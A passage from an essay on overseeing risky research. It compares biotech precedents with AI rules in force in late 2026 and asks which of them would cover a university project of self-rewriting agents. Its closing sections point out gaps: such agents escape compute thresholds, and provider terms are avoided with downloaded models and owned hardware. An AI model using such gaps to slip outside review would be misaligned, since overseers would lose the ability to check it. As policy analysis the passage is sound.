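The board's report is good evidence that people without specialist training can reach a careful decision about an unfamiliar risk if they have time and access to experts who disagree. It is weaker evidence that they would catch something the experts had missed, because the board relied on those same experts to describe the hazards and took the NIH Guidelines as its starting point.

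The ordinance had one clear advantage over the Guidelines: it applied to everyone doing recombinant DNA work in the city, including companies with no federal money. Biotechnology firms still moved there, and some preferred settled rules to the risk of a dispute elsewhere. But the city's authority ended at its boundary, so a company that disliked the rules could have moved to the next town.

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for *Spirit of Asilomar*, a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited ethicists, artists, security experts and others as well as biologists, and the agenda included biological weapons, AI and mirror organisms. The participants produced a collection of appeals on separate subjects, while those in 1975 had agreed on one set of rules for one technique. That difference lends some support to Berg, since the broader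 group discussed more of the concerns left out in 1975 but was less able to give scientists practical guidance.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Ethics committees at American universities protect the people who take part in experiments, so a study of AI with no human subjects may get no ethical review at all. Under federal rules, the committees also should not consider the long-range effects of applying what the research finds. Stanford University tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review, which relied on control over research funding, as the biologists' system did.

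*Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues, describes a Stanford AI grant programme that required applicants to explain their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes or a discussion. Researchers received their money only after completing the process.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are encouraging given the extra paperwork, but they are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and the study could not show whether the changes prevented any harm. Stanford could also set whatever conditions it liked because it was giving away its own money, whereas a company that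 pays for its own research has no outside funder to impose conditions.

### What binds AI developers in late 2026

Lawmakers have focused on the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026). Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before training a model.

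The European Union comes closer to advance review. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will, which can be before training ends. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test such models, fine their developers and have a model withdrawn from the market. But the Act generally exempts research and development that takes place before a product goes on sale.

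In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

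An embedded evaluator could learn about a risky run before it starts, which neither American law guarantees. The evaluator would also not be an employee, which would avoid one weakness of the biosafety committee. The company would still decide what the evaluator may see, and it could end the arrangement. An evaluator who can only give advice has less power than the P3CO panel, whose recommendations at least went to an agency that could withhold funding.

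### Which rules would reach the test project

Suppose a small university team wants to run the test project around a language model that another company trained.

| Rule or promise | Would it reach the project before the first generation? |
|---|---|
| July 2026 biology policy | No, because the project is not life-science research |
| Ethics and Society Review | Yes, if the team applies for a grant that requires it |
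| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, because the team trains no large model |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because the project is research and the team is not selling anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if Anthropic or OpenAI runs the project itself |
| White House accord | Only if a signatory runs it and its internal controls cover it |

The American and European thresholds are based on the computing used in training, and the test project would use none because its core model stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept its core model fixed, yet it made large gains. A team could therefore make an agent much more capable without getting any closer to the point where these laws apply.

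A local ordinance like the one in Cambridge could cover the project regardless of who paid for it. But it would work badly, because the team could rent a computer in another state within a few minutes. A biology laboratory with sealed rooms and filtered air is much harder to move.

The company that supplies the language model has more immediate power. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company could require a description of the project and the committee's approval before giving the team access, and cut off the agents if the team broke the terms. This would work like a funding condition, with computing in place of money. A team that downloaded a freely available model and paid for its own hardware could avoid these terms. No American law would then require anyone outside the team to look at the plan before the first agent began rewriting itself.
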